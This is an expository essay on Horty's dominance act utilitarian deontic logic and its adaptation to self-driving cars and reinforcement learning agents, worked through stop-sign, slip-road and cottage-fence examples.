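# Strengths and weaknesses of act utilitarian deontic logics for guiding autonomous agents

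## Obligations, choices and branching futures

Act utilitarian deontic logics are formal systems that derive what an agent ought to do from the values of the futures its actions leave open. They form a branch of deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher John Horty developed the best-known one, dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), in the 1990s for use in ethics. Since 2020 researchers at Oregon State University have adapted it to self-driving cars and to agents that learn by trial and error. The approach appeals to engineers because they can calculate an agent's duties from a model of its available choices and a score for each outcome, instead of writing a separate rule for every situation.

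Four statements about a car approaching a stop sign make different claims. "The car will stop" is a prediction, and it may be true only because the engine is about to die. "The car can stop" is about ability. "The car sees to it that it stops" means that the car itself brings about the stop. "The car ought to stop" states an obligation, which can be true even if the car drives straight through. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) draws the same distinctions for a lane change and argues that temporal logic, the usual tool for specifying such systems, cannot express the obligation.

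Temporal logic describes what is true over a course of events. "Always A" means that A holds at every moment from now on, "eventually A" that it holds at some moment from now on, and "next A" that it holds one step from now. A car that "eventually" stops might therefore stop a mile past the stop sign. These logics cannot express a requirement that holds but is not met. Their basic operator is a kind of necessity, and if A is necessary then A is true. If "necessary" is read as "obligatory", then every car that ought to stop does stop, and it is a contradiction to say that a car ought to stop but did not. Since a contradiction implies everything, the logic cannot be used to work out what a car should do after it has run the sign.

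Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed a way around this. They added to ordinary modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) a symbol *d*, meaning that all the relevant demands are met. "A is obligatory" then abbreviates "necessarily, if *d* then A", and a car can violate that obligation without contradiction. But somebody has to decide by hand which futures satisfy *d*, and that takes most of the effort. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted a logic that derives the obligations from preferences among outcomes.

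### Ideal worlds

Scholars in the Islamic world compared obligation with necessity as early as the tenth century, but the symbolic study of obligation is modern. Ernst Mally published a system in 1926 which implied that whatever is obligatory is true, a result he reluctantly accepted. The field began to grow rapidly with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Standard deontic logic grew out of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats that system as the benchmark.

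Write O*A* for "it is obligatory that A". Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- If O(*A* → *B*) and O*A*, then O*B*.
- If O*A*, then not O(not-*A*). Obligations never conflict.
- If *A* is a theorem of the logic, so is O*A*.

By definition, A is permissible if not-A is not obligatory, and forbidden if not-A is obligatory. The third principle oddly makes every logical truth obligatory, and von Wright rejected it, as McNamara (2010) notes in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. Later logicians kept it mostly because it makes the mathematics neater.

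Possible worlds give O its meaning. Each world has a non-empty set of worlds that are acceptable relative to it, often called its ideal worlds. O*A* is true at a world when A is true at all of its ideal worlds. If the car stops in every ideal world, it ought to stop, though the actual world need not be among the ideal ones.

Logicians classify this system as KD, after the first two principles, K and D, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* confirm the label. Horty's ought is also of the KD type. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) lists axioms for it, including that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, but none implies that the agent does it. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer 2021) incorrectly classifies both as S5. S5 contains the axiom "if necessary, then true",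 so in an S5 logic of obligation nobody ever violates a duty. Yet the survey's own case for deontic logic is that norms, such as a stop sign, can be violated. The error may come from the neighbouring operators "it is settled that" and "sees to it that", which are S5 in these systems and do imply truth.

Standard deontic logic evaluates states of affairs but does not represent the agent who is supposed to act, which is a larger gap when the aim is to guide autonomous agents. Bartha (2002), in a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, treats the distinction between what ought to be and what a particular agent ought to do as central to Horty's project. A logic needs agents, choices and an open future to make that distinction.

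### One small tree

An example with the car and one cyclist shows all of these. At moment *m* the car is some way short of the sign and can brake early or coast. If it coasts, it reaches moment *m′* just before the line, where it can brake hard or roll through. At *m′* the cyclist, arriving from the side, can cross or wait. That makes five complete courses of events.

| History | What happens | Car stops at the line | Value |
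|---|---|---|---|
| *h*1 | Car brakes early | Yes | 9 |
| *h*2 | Car coasts, then brakes hard; cyclist crosses | Yes | 7 |
| *h*3 | Car coasts, then brakes hard; cyclist waits | Yes | 7 |
| *h*4 | Car coasts, then rolls through; cyclist waits | No | 10 |
| *h*5 | Car coasts, then rolls through; cyclist crosses and is hit | No | 0 |

A moment is a point in a branching tree of time. The tree forks only towards the future, so each moment has one past and possibly many continuations. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way the world could go. All five histories pass through *m*, and all but *h*1 pass through *m′*. A sentence about the future has no truth value at a moment alone, because its truth can depend on the history. For example, "The car will stop" is true at *m* on *h*2 but false on *h*4. Logicians therefore evaluate every formula at a moment and a history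 together, written *m/h*, and call a sentence settled at *m* when it is true on every history through *m*. The engineering versions combine this with the temporal operators, so a designer can write "on every history, the car eventually stops" or "on some history, the car stops next".

In these logics, an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has chosen it. At *m* the car's actions are braking early, {*h*1}, and coasting, {*h*2, *h*3, *h*4, *h*5}. At *m′* they are braking hard, {*h*2, *h*3}, and rolling through, {*h*4, *h*5}. Each history through a moment must belong to exactly one of the agent's actions at that moment, and histories that stay together past that moment must belong to the same action. The four coasting histories stay together until *m′*, so at *m* the car can choose to coast but cannot choose whether to brake hard until it reaches *m′*.

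The operator that gives this family of logics its name is "sees to it that", or stit. Agent α sees to it that A, at *m/h*, when A is true on every history in the action α takes there:

$$m/h \models [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A] \quad\text{iff}\quad \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha(h) \subseteq |A|_m$$

Here $\mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha(h)$ is the action at *m* that contains *h*, and $|A|_m$ is the set of histories through *m* on which A holds. The *c* is for Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar operator in the 1960s.

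At *m* on *h*2, the car will stop at the sign, but it does not yet see to it that it stops, because coasting leaves *h*4 and *h*5 open. It can stop, in the sense that another action, braking early, guarantees a stop. One moment later on *h*2, the car brakes hard. Both remaining histories include a stop, so the car now sees to it that it stops. Whether it ought to stop is still undetermined, because the analysis has not yet used the column of values.

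Under the Chellas operator, an agent sees to it that A even when A is true whatever the agent does. If the road is sheet ice and the car runs the sign on every history, the car "sees to it" that it runs the sign, whichever action it takes. The deliberative variant, *dstit*, blocks this by also requiring that A fail on at least one history through *m*, so the car on the ice does not see to it that it runs the sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) shows that the two operators are interdefinable. An agent deliberatively sees to it that A when it sees to it in Chellas's sense and A is not already settled. Philosophers have long disputed whether human agency needs a real alternative, but the extra condition is harmless for a controller with a listed set of actions, and it helps an engineer tell a fault of the car from a fact about the road.

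Both operators require a choice to guarantee its result, which is a more serious weakness. McNamara's review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty* describes someone who aims a gun, fires and hits a victim. If a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, then no choice available to the shooter guaranteed the hit, and on the stit analysis the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. Similarly, if the tree for a car includes even one history on which the brakes fail, however improbable, braking early no longer guarantees a stop. The car then cannot see to it that it stops, and because "ought" implies "can" in these logics, making the model more realistic has removed the car's duty to stop. The modeller can leave out rare failures, or can weaken what the car must ensure to "a stop with probability at least 0.99", though this second option requires a logic with probabilities.

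The remaining rule about choices is that agents choose independently. If we combine any one action from each agent at a moment, at least one history must contain that combination. At *m′* the car and the cyclist have two actions each, and the four combinations are exactly *h*2 to *h*5. The car cannot remove the cyclist's option of crossing by braking at that same moment, though an earlier choice can remove it. If the car had braked at *m*, the two would never have met at *m′*. The rule makes some traffic situations harder to model. Two cars may head for the same gap, but they cannot both take it, so a model that gives each car the action "take the gap" breaks the rule. The modeller has to notice this, describe the actions as "steer for the gap" instead, which is probably the better description anyway, and include the history in which the cars collide.

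### Values and utilitarianism

The last column of the table is a value function, which formally just assigns one number to each history. That number does not change from moment to moment and is the same for all agents. The values above are those of a designer who strongly wants to avoid collisions and also dislikes hard braking and losing three seconds at an empty junction.

With those numbers, the ideal-world approach gives the wrong result. The best history through *m* is *h*4, in which the car rolls past the sign and nobody is there. If what ought to be is whatever holds on the best histories, it ought to be that the car runs the sign. But no action available to the car guarantees *h*4, because rolling through also leaves *h*5 possible. Horty instead ranks the actions, which requires its own rules, and derives the agent's obligations from the best ones.

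Act utilitarianism as an ethical theory holds that an act is right when no available alternative would produce more total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. Horty's logic also judges acts by their outcomes, but it doesn't specify what makes an outcome good, so McNamara describes it as really consequentialist. Horty allowed the number assigned to each history to represent total utility, average utility or some measure sensitive to distribution, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen likewise give it no fixed meaning. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, the value of a history is the shortest time to collision anywhere along it, and the logic works equally well with this value even though it doesn't measure happiness. Objections to utilitarian ethics therefore don't immediately apply to the formalism, and the formalism doesn't support utilitarianism, though whether the assigned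 numbers can be trusted is a separate problem.

Act utilitarian deontic logic still assigns each history a single number. Bartha points out that this assumes all agents' interests have already been merged into one scale, which leaves no way to represent a conflict between what is good for one agent and what is good for the group. Bartha would let values vary from agent to agent and allow some outcomes to be incomparable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explicitly adopt the shared scale as a simplification, on the grounds that the traffic rules they study assume every car is trying to avoid every collision. That is reasonable for collisions but less so for right of way, where drivers want different things.

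### From philosophy to machines

Horty set out the analysis in a 1996 article and at length in his 2001 book. The branching tree goes back to Arthur Prior's work on the logic of time and to Richmond Thomason, and the theory of agency comes from Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, who began publishing on stit in 1988. Horty added the values and a way of ranking actions borrowed from decision theory. In 2004 Yuko Murakami gave a set of axioms for a simplified version, without time or conditional obligations, and a year later Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello implemented that version in software as a step towards ethical robots. According to Murakami, the simplified version is essentially standard deontic logic, including its paradoxes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper restored the temporal part and applied the logic to a published set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

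Learning agents start from a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call it the most common model in machine learning for decisions under uncertainty. For the car, a state might be its speed and its distance from the sign. A reward is a number that the agent receives as it moves from state to state, such as minus one for every second on the road. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "within thirty metres of a stop sign, brake". Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

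An MDP can be unfolded into a tree of moments and histories by starting in some state and repeatedly following every action to every state it might lead to. Each action leaves some histories open, and the value of a history is the sum of its rewards. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) draws this correspondence for a later logic, expected act utilitarianism (EAU), which ranks actions by expected value and so uses the probabilities that DAU ignores. The correspondence lets a logic designed for arguments in ethics apply to an agent trained only on states and rewards. It also introduces a second use of numbers, because in Makarova and Abbas's setup the reward represents the mission, such as getting from A to B quickly, and the deontic formula limits how the agent may pursue it.

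### A first assessment

Shea-Blymyer's 2021 survey was a first attempt to judge whether dominance act utilitarian (DAU) logic suits machines that have to follow norms. It compares logical specification with two alternatives. A car can learn traffic rules from examples of human driving, but then nobody can enforce a given rule directly or predict how new training data will change the others. A designer can instead deliberately write norms into the controller as costs and constraints, but this gives no method for reasoning about how the norms interact. A logical specification does. The survey finds that DAU can handle agency, time and conditional obligations in one language. It also finds that DAU cannot express a duty that is impossible to fulfil or a true moral dilemma, and that its expressiveness makes it computationally demanding.

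A designer needs the logic to yield duties that are correct, specific and computable. A duty is correct if the machine really has it, and even a sound derivation can yield an incorrect one if the tree of futures or the values assigned to them are wrong. The duties can also be less specific than they seem, since an obligation gives guidance only if it rules out something the agent could otherwise do. In DAU, anything already settled counts as obligatory, so a car that cannot stop on sheet ice formally ought to run the stop sign, and every agent has infinitely many duties to make logical truths true.

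The survey is too pessimistic about computability in one respect. It reports that satisfiability, the question whether any model makes a formula true, is undecidable for stit logics with two or more agents, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. The undecidability arises when the language also describes what groups of agents jointly see to. For individual agents without temporal operators, satisfiability is decidable, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report decidability for a logic with several agents, obligations, knowledge and belief. An engineer with a finished design usually has the easier task of checking whether one particular obligation holds in one particular model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had already published an algorithm for that in 2020.

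## How dominance turns outcomes into obligations

DAU derives duties by comparing actions with one another, and one traffic scene is enough to show how. A car on a motorway slip road wants to enter a lane in which a truck is approaching. The car can yield and slot in behind the truck, merge hard in front of it, or stop at the end of the slip road. At the same moment the truck driver either holds speed or eases off. Each pair of choices leads to one history, and a designer has valued the six histories like this:

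| Car's action | Truck holds speed | Truck eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8 | 9 |
| Merge hard | 3 | 10 |
| Stop | 2 | 4 |

The 3 is a near miss, and the 10 is a quick, smooth merge.

### From values to duties

An action is a set of histories, so the comparison starts with sets. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, write Horty's ordering as

$$Z \le Y \quad\text{iff}\quad \mathit{Value}(h) \le \mathit{Value}(h')\ \text{ for all } h \in Z \text{ and } h' \in Y$$

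Y is at least as good as Z when every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in Z. Y is strictly better when Z is not also at least as good as Y. Yielding, with values {8, 9}, is strictly better than stopping, with {2, 4}. Yielding and merging hard, with {3, 10}, are incomparable, because merging hard has one outcome better than both of yielding's and one worse than both. The ordering is so demanding that, as McNamara points out, a set of histories with unequal values is not even at least as good as itself. This is odd but harmless here, since only strict comparisons remove an action from consideration.

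On this plain ordering merging hard is not better than stopping either, because 3 is less than 4. But the 3 and the 4 belong to different choices by the truck driver. If the truck holds speed, merging hard is worth 3 and stopping is worth 2. If the truck eases off, the values are 10 and 4. Merging hard wins both times, so it seems safe to prefer it without knowing what the driver will do. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning. Horty builds it in by comparing actions separately within each combination of choices open to the other agents. Write $\mathit{State}^m_\alpha$ for the set of those combinations at moment *m*, as seen by agent α. Then

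$$K \preceq K' \quad\text{iff}\quad K \cap S \le K' \cap S\ \text{ for every } S \in \mathit{State}^m_\alpha$$

and *K′* dominates *K*, written $K \prec K'$, when this holds and the reverse does not.

Comparing actions case by case can produce duties that the plain ordering does not. *Session 10* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a student who can study or slack while an administrator picks a tough or an easy examiner. Studying is better than slacking under either examiner, but the two ranges of outcomes overlap, so the plain ordering doesn't rank one action above the other. Sure-thing reasoning compares the actions under each examiner separately and so gives the student a duty to study.

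The optimal actions are the ones that no other action dominates:

$$\mathit{Optimal}^m_\alpha = \{K \in \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha : \text{there is no } K' \in \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha \text{ with } K \prec K'\}$$

Dominance cannot run in a circle, so if an agent has a finite number of actions, at least one is undominated. This depends on the rule that agents choose independently, which ensures that every cell of the table contains at least one history. A comparison with an empty cell would be trivially true in both directions, and the ordering would no longer be transitive.

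The dominance ought, written ⊙, then requires whatever all the optimal actions have in common:

$$m/h \models \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A] \quad\text{iff}\quad K \subseteq |A|_m\ \text{ for every } K \in \mathit{Optimal}^m_\alpha$$

On the slip road, yielding dominates stopping, but neither yielding nor merging hard dominates the other. Both are therefore optimal, and the car ought to ensure only what both guarantee. Both get the car onto the motorway without stopping, so it has a duty to do that, but it has no duty to yield or to avoid the near miss. If the designer learns that trucks on this road hold their speed ninety-nine times in a hundred, merging hard will almost certainly lead to the near miss, but the car's duties don't change.

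A car that sets its throttle on a continuous scale may have infinitely many actions and no best one. Horty gives a more general definition for such cases. The agent ought to see to it that A if, for every action that fails to guarantee A, some action dominates it and guarantees A, and every action at least as good as the dominating action also guarantees A. With finitely many actions, this gives the same duties as before. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives the example of an agent who picks a natural number, where each number's value is the number itself. No number is optimal, but the agent still ought to pick one greater than 2, and it has no duty to pick an even one.

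Permission is the dual of obligation. The agent has permission to see to it that A when it has no duty to see to it that not-A:

$$P[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A] \;:=\; \neg\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg A]$$

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret this to mean that the agent can ensure A without violating any obligation. The formula is weaker than that, because it is true whenever some optimal action leaves A possible, even if the agent cannot ensure A. For example, if A is "there is a near miss", the formula is true because merging hard is optimal and leaves a near miss possible, yet no action open to the car guarantees one. An engineer can express the stronger reading by nesting the operators. "The agent has no duty to refrain from seeing to it that A", or $\neg\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A]]$, is true exactly when some optimal action guarantees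 A. Under this formula, the car may join the motorway by merging hard but is not permitted to bring about a near miss.

The choice of cases also needs care, because sure-thing reasoning misleads whenever the agent's action influences which case comes about. *Session 10* illustrates this with another student, taken from Horty. Slacking is worth 6 if the student passes and 2 if the student fails, while studying is worth 4 and 0. Slacking is therefore better by two points in both cases. But if the chance of passing is 80% after studying and 10% after slacking, studying averages 3.2 and slacking 2.4. A designer who sorted a car's futures into "collision" and "no collision" would similarly find that driving faster is better in both cases because it saves time, even though it makes a collision more likely.

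DAU avoids this problem because its cases come only from the simultaneous choices of other agents, which the agent cannot influence. Chance events therefore do not count as cases. Suppose a patch of ice, rather than a driver's decision, separates the two columns of the slip-road table. DAU then has only one case, and merging hard no longer dominates stopping. The modeller can recover the two cases by treating the weather as another agent, but this is legitimate only if the weather takes effect at the same moment as the car's choice and independently of it. It would not cover a tyre that bursts because the car accelerated.

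### The gambling problem

Requiring an agent to do its part in the best history, which would have the car run the stop sign, is an old idea in philosophy. It is called the Meinong–Chisholm reduction, and it holds that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the agent does it.

Horty's gambling problem shows where this goes wrong. An agent has $5 and can stake it on a coin toss. She ends up with $10 if she wins, nothing if she loses, and $5 if she declines the bet. On the best history she bets and wins, so it ought to be that she bets, and by the reduction she ought to bet. This argument doesn't depend on the odds, so it would still hold if her chance of winning were one in a million. Bartha calls the example completely convincing. In DAU, betting has the values {0, 10} and declining has the value 5. Neither dominates the other, so she has no duty to bet or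 to decline.

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) explain in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* that the reduction ranks histories when it should rank actions. What ought to be depends on which histories are best, but what an agent ought to do depends on which actions are best, because an agent can choose only an action, not one of its histories. *Session 10* lists an even stranger result of the reduction's starting point: it ought to be that the gambler wins, and it also ought to be that she does not see to it that she wins. Both hold because on the best history she wins by luck, and no action of hers guarantees the win.

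Peter Geach objected to the reduction on the grounds that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so an obligation on Fred would automatically become an obligation on Ginger. Horty answered, as McNamara recounts, that the objection conflates three claims: that the two dance, that Fred sees to it that they dance, and that Ginger sees to it that they dance. Only the first is symmetrical, so the objection fails. Horty rejected the reduction for a different reason, the gambling problem.

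Separating what ought to be from what an agent ought to do is DAU's main conceptual gain, and it matters at least as much for machines as for gamblers. A planner that searches for the trajectory with the highest value and executes its first move follows the reduction. On the slip road, it would merge hard to reach the best value in the table, 10, assuming that the truck driver eases off. DAU does not oblige an agent to pursue a best case that depends on someone else.

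Bartha notes that the gambling example does not fit a utilitarian value function. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as the gambler's, every outcome has the same total, and the history where she wins is no longer the best. This is easy to fix by replacing the bet, as Bartha suggests, with a decision on whether to allow research that could bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster, where the gains and losses fall on everybody.

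McNamara questions an assumption in the argument against the reduction, that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. Under this principle, betting ought to be because winning is best and requires betting. Many deontic logicians doubt the principle, and if it fails, the reduction might survive with a different account of what ought to be. The planner would still bet, though, because it carries out every step of the best trajectory.

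### What follows from an obligation

Three laws follow almost immediately from the definition of ⊙. Ought implies can, because at least one action is optimal and every optimal action guarantees whatever is obligatory. An agent's obligations never conflict, because an action that guaranteed both A and not-A would contain no histories. Obligations are also closed under consequence, because if every optimal action guarantees A, and A implies B, then every optimal action guarantees B. The second law extends to pairs of agents, as McNamara notes. If the car ought to ensure A and the truck driver ought to ensure not-A, then A would be both true and false on some history where both take optimal actions.

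The slip road is a counterexample to the S5 label in Shea-Blymyer's survey, because S5 includes the principle "if A is obligatory, then A". The car ought to join the motorway without stopping, since both optimal actions guarantee it, but it stops on two of the six histories. The axioms in van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* accordingly do not include this principle, and Murakami does not class the ought as S5 either.

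The S5 label is still an understandable mistake, because the dominance ought obeys the rest of S5. Which actions are optimal depends on the moment, not the history, so whether something is obligatory is always settled. Therefore, if A is obligatory, it is obligatory that A is obligatory, and if A is not obligatory, it is obligatory that A is not obligatory. The missing law also holds in a weakened form, since the agent ought to see to it that if A is obligatory, then A. *Session 10* proves all three laws for what ought to be, and the same proofs work for DAU. Logicians call a system with these laws KD45.

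Murakami also proved that, in her simplified version of the logic, every consistent formula is true in some finite model whose histories all have the value 0 or 1. Grading outcomes more finely therefore adds no new laws, and the laws alone cannot help a designer choose between the values 8 and 9. The finer values matter only when someone works out the duties in a particular model, as in the slip road example.

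The law of closure leads to the best-known puzzle about obligation, which goes back to Alf Ross. You ought to post the letter. Posting it implies posting it or burning it. So you ought to post it or burn it, which sounds like permission to burn it. Pigozzi and van der Torre report the usual diagnosis, that the oddity comes from the way "or" works in ordinary language. In DAU the conclusion is harmless. It means that every optimal action satisfies "post or burn", which is true because every optimal action involves posting the letter. Burning the letter also satisfies "post or burn", but it isn't optimal, so the agent is still forbidden to do it.

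Software that treats each derived obligation as a goal in its own right can go wrong, and Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that reading obligations as goals leads naturally into planning. If the goal is "post or burn" and the fireplace is nearer than the postbox, a planner burns the letter and reports success. Keeping a goal after the reason for it has gone is just as dangerous. Suppose a robot derives "post or burn" in the morning and stores it, and the last collection has gone by the afternoon. If DAU is applied again then, the robot no longer has a duty to post the letter, because it can't, and the weaker duty to post or burn it also lapses unless something else supports it. But the robot still has the stored goal, which it can now meet only by burning the letter.

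A designer can prevent both failures by giving the planner the strongest obligation and using the weaker ones only as checks. In DAU the strongest obligation is to take an optimal action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's symbol $a^*$, introduced for a different purpose, expresses this because it is true on exactly the histories that belong to optimal actions. Every other obligation follows from $a^*$, so a planner that satisfies it satisfies them all. If the planner is given only some of the weaker obligations, it may satisfy them and still choose a non-optimal action.

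Changing the operator to the deliberative version of "sees to it that" helps less. This version is not closed under consequence, and according to Murakami its supporters claimed that it avoids Ross's paradox. She argues that the paradox returns once one adds that agents can do what they ought to do. In the letter example, the deliberative version blocks the inference from "post" to "post or burn" only if one of the two is bound to happen anyway. If the agent can also leave the letter on the desk, the inference still holds. Murakami proposes that a choice should match the command exactly and not merely fall within it, which resembles giving the planner only the strongest obligation.

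Shea-Blymyer and Abbas met a related problem when they formalised the traffic rule that drivers must not take the right of way. Under their formula, a car obeys the rule if it does not proceed or if everybody else has given way. They then proved that if an agent ought to ensure A or B, and A has become impossible, the agent ought to ensure B. A car that cannot help skidding forward on a wet road would therefore have a duty to make everybody else give way, which they rightly call unreasonable. They replaced the formula with one requiring that, whenever the car has not been granted the right of way, it does not proceed. But "if not granted, then not proceeding" is logically equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so their theorem also applies to the new formula. A better solution is to accept that the rule lapses during the skid. Ought implies can, and a car cannot guarantee what other drivers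 choose, so it has no duty to make them give way.

### When ranges of outcomes overlap

Under the designer's values, the car approaching the stop sign never has a duty to stop, although not stopping could kill somebody. At the line, braking hard is worth 7 whatever the cyclist does, while rolling through is worth 10 if the cyclist waits and 0 if the cyclist crosses, so neither action dominates the other. The same is true earlier on, when braking early is worth 9 and coasting leads to outcomes worth anything from 0 to 10. The car would have a duty to stop if the designer lowered the value of rolling through an empty junction from 10 to 7 or less. That may be the right thing to do, but it means writing the traffic rule into the values by hand, which DAU was supposed to make unnecessary.

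The same thing happens whenever the outcomes of different actions overlap within a case, as they nearly always do in realistic models. Suppose a modeller adds to every action one history in which a tyre bursts and the car crashes, with value 0. Each action then has a worst outcome of 0 and some better ones in the same case. One action can dominate another only if its worst outcome in that case is at least as good as the other's best, so no action dominates any other. Every action is therefore optimal, and the car keeps only the duties it would fulfil whatever it did. One such history per action is enough, even at odds of a billion to one. Treating the burst as another agent's choice would restore the duties, but only for bursts that don't depend on how the car drives.

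Dominance can also make a duty depend on a small difference in value while ignoring a very large one. If the value of the smooth merge on the slip road falls from 10 to 9 and nothing else changes, yielding does at least as well as merging hard in both columns and better in one, so the car ought to yield. At 9.1, that duty disappears. Yet the value of the near miss can drop from 3 to minus a million without changing any duty.

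McNamara makes this the main objection to Horty's theory. Suppose you have promised to keep an appointment and can get there only by car. Another driver could run a light and kill you at any junction on the way, and you can rule this out only by staying at home. Driving to the appointment therefore does not dominate staying at home, so under the theory you have no obligation to keep the appointment. Because so many obligations depend on what other people could do, McNamara concludes that there will be "far too few dominance oughts".

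McNamara does not conclude that expected value supplies what dominance lacks, as its advocates would, because people who keep their appointments have no numerical probabilities for the junctions either. They must be relying on something other than dominance and, apparently, other than expected value, possibly trust. Bentzen (2011) generalised Horty's ought to situations in which an agent relies on others, so that it can be rational to act on more than the sure-thing principle allows. A car that enters a junction on a green light relies in this way on cross traffic to stop.

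There is a respectable case for leaving the gamble optional, as DAU does. Horty avoided expected value because he thought that probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for the choices of other agents. Pigozzi and van der Torre agree that without the odds there is no reason to take the gamble or to refuse it. More adventurous people will take it, but that is a matter of temperament, and a logic of obligation should not impose a duty either way. McNamara accepts that Horty is right about what would be reasonable for an agent who knew only what a dominance model contains. The duties that DAU does impose are also unusually safe. If one action dominates another, it has a higher expected value under any probabilities, as long as each history has some chance of occurring and the agent's choice does not affect the chances of the cases. An engineer who later obtains good statistics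 will then never have to withdraw a duty that DAU derived from the same tree and values.

But the premise of that defence is usually false for a self-driving car. Its designers have accident records, and its sensors measure how fast the truck is closing and whether it is slowing down. This information is imperfect but useful, and DAU discards it. The obvious fix is to rank actions by expected value, as EAU does.

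In the designs that use these logics, obligations limit how a machine pursues its mission. Where it has no obligation, the machine does whatever best serves that mission. A car whose mission is to arrive quickly, and which has no duty to yield, will therefore merge hard.

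## Violated, impossible and conflicting obligations

On the slip road, the car has no duty to yield, because merging hard turns out better if the truck driver eases off. But if the driver holds speed, yielding is worth 8, merging hard 3 and stopping 2, so it seems the car ought to yield in that case. DAU expresses such claims with a separate operator, the conditional obligation, which also covers an agent that has broken a rule and still has to decide what to do.

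### Duties under a condition

To find what an agent ought to do given φ, ignore the histories on which φ is false and rank the actions by the rest. Let *X* be the set of histories through *m* on which φ is true. In Shea-Blymyer's presentation of Horty's definition, an action is available if it leaves φ possible:

$$\mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha/X = \{K \in \mathit{Choice}^m_\alpha : K \cap X \neq \emptyset\}$$

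Dominance then compares only histories in *X*:

$$K \preceq_X K' \quad\text{iff}\quad K \cap S \cap X \le K' \cap S \cap X\ \text{ for every } S \in \mathit{State}^m_\alpha$$

The agent ought to see to it that A, given φ, when every available action that no other dominates in this sense guarantees A:

$$m/h \models \odot([\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A]/\varphi) \quad\text{iff}\quad K \subseteq |A|_m\ \text{ for every } K \in \mathit{Optimal}^m_\alpha/X$$

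An available action doesn't have to guarantee φ, since φ may depend on other agents or on the agent's own later choices. For example, if φ is "the truck holds its speed", yielding is better than both alternatives, so given φ, the car ought to yield.

"If the truck holds speed, then the car ought to yield" is a different claim when "if" has its ordinary logical meaning. Its second half is a plain obligation, which depends on a comparison of all six histories, and the car has no plain obligation to yield. The claim is therefore false wherever the truck holds speed. Where the truck eases off, the claim is true only because logicians count any "if" sentence with a false first half as true. "If the truck holds speed, then the car ought to crash" is true there for the same reason.

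A conditional duty therefore doesn't become a plain duty as soon as its condition is true. That step, known as factual detachment, works in DAU only when the condition is settled, because *X* then contains every history and the conditional and plain duties coincide. This restriction suits a machine like the car, which chooses at the same moment as the truck driver and so cannot act on what the driver is about to do.

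Conditions also help when a rare disaster that could follow any action, such as a tyre burst, removes duties. Given that no tyre bursts, the original ranking returns. However, a conditional duty to ensure A requires the optimal actions to guarantee A on all their histories, including those on which the condition is false. Given that no tyre bursts, the car ought to yield or merge hard, but it has no conditional duty to reach the motorway, because both actions still contain a history with a burst. The designer has to repeat the condition inside the duty: given that no tyre bursts, the car ought to ensure that it reaches the motorway if no tyre bursts.

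The definition of conditional duty also fails when no action is optimal. Suppose a car and a truck each steer for one of three gaps on a roundabout. Ending up just behind the truck is worth 2 to the car, just ahead of it 1, and in the same gap 0. Given that they pick different gaps, any two of the car's options can be compared only when the truck takes the remaining gap. Gap 2 then dominates gap 1, gap 3 dominates gap 2, and gap 1 dominates gap 3. No action is optimal, so "every optimal action guarantees A" is vacuously true for any A, and the car has a conditional duty to do everything, including contradictions. Software that computes conditional duties should check that at least one action is optimal.

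### The cottage fence

Conditional obligation matters most for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because an agent has violated another obligation. In Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's best-known example, from 1996, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The cottage in the example does have a fence.

These three statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic if translated in the obvious way. The second and third imply that there ought to be a white fence. A white fence is a fence, so by closure there ought to be a fence, which contradicts the first statement.

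Suppose the owner has three possible actions in DAU: having no fence, worth 9, a white fence, worth 8, or an unpainted fence, worth 7. Having no fence dominates the other two, so the owner ought to have no fence. Given that there is a fence, only the other two actions remain, and the owner ought to have a white one. These obligations don't conflict because they come from comparing different sets of histories.

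Whether "there is a fence" fits with them depends on how one reads it. If it means only that a fence is possible, it is true in this model and nobody has done anything wrong. If it means that the owner sees to it that there is a fence, the owner violates the main duty, but the three statements are still consistent, as they should be in a logic of violation.

If a fence is unavoidable, so that every history contains one, then the owner ought to have a fence, because in DAU anything settled is obligatory. Adding the premise that the owner ought *not* to have one produces a contradiction, from which any statement can be derived. Shea-Blymyer considers this a flaw, because people can reason about norms that nobody can meet, and would still paint their fences white if every cottage had a fence.

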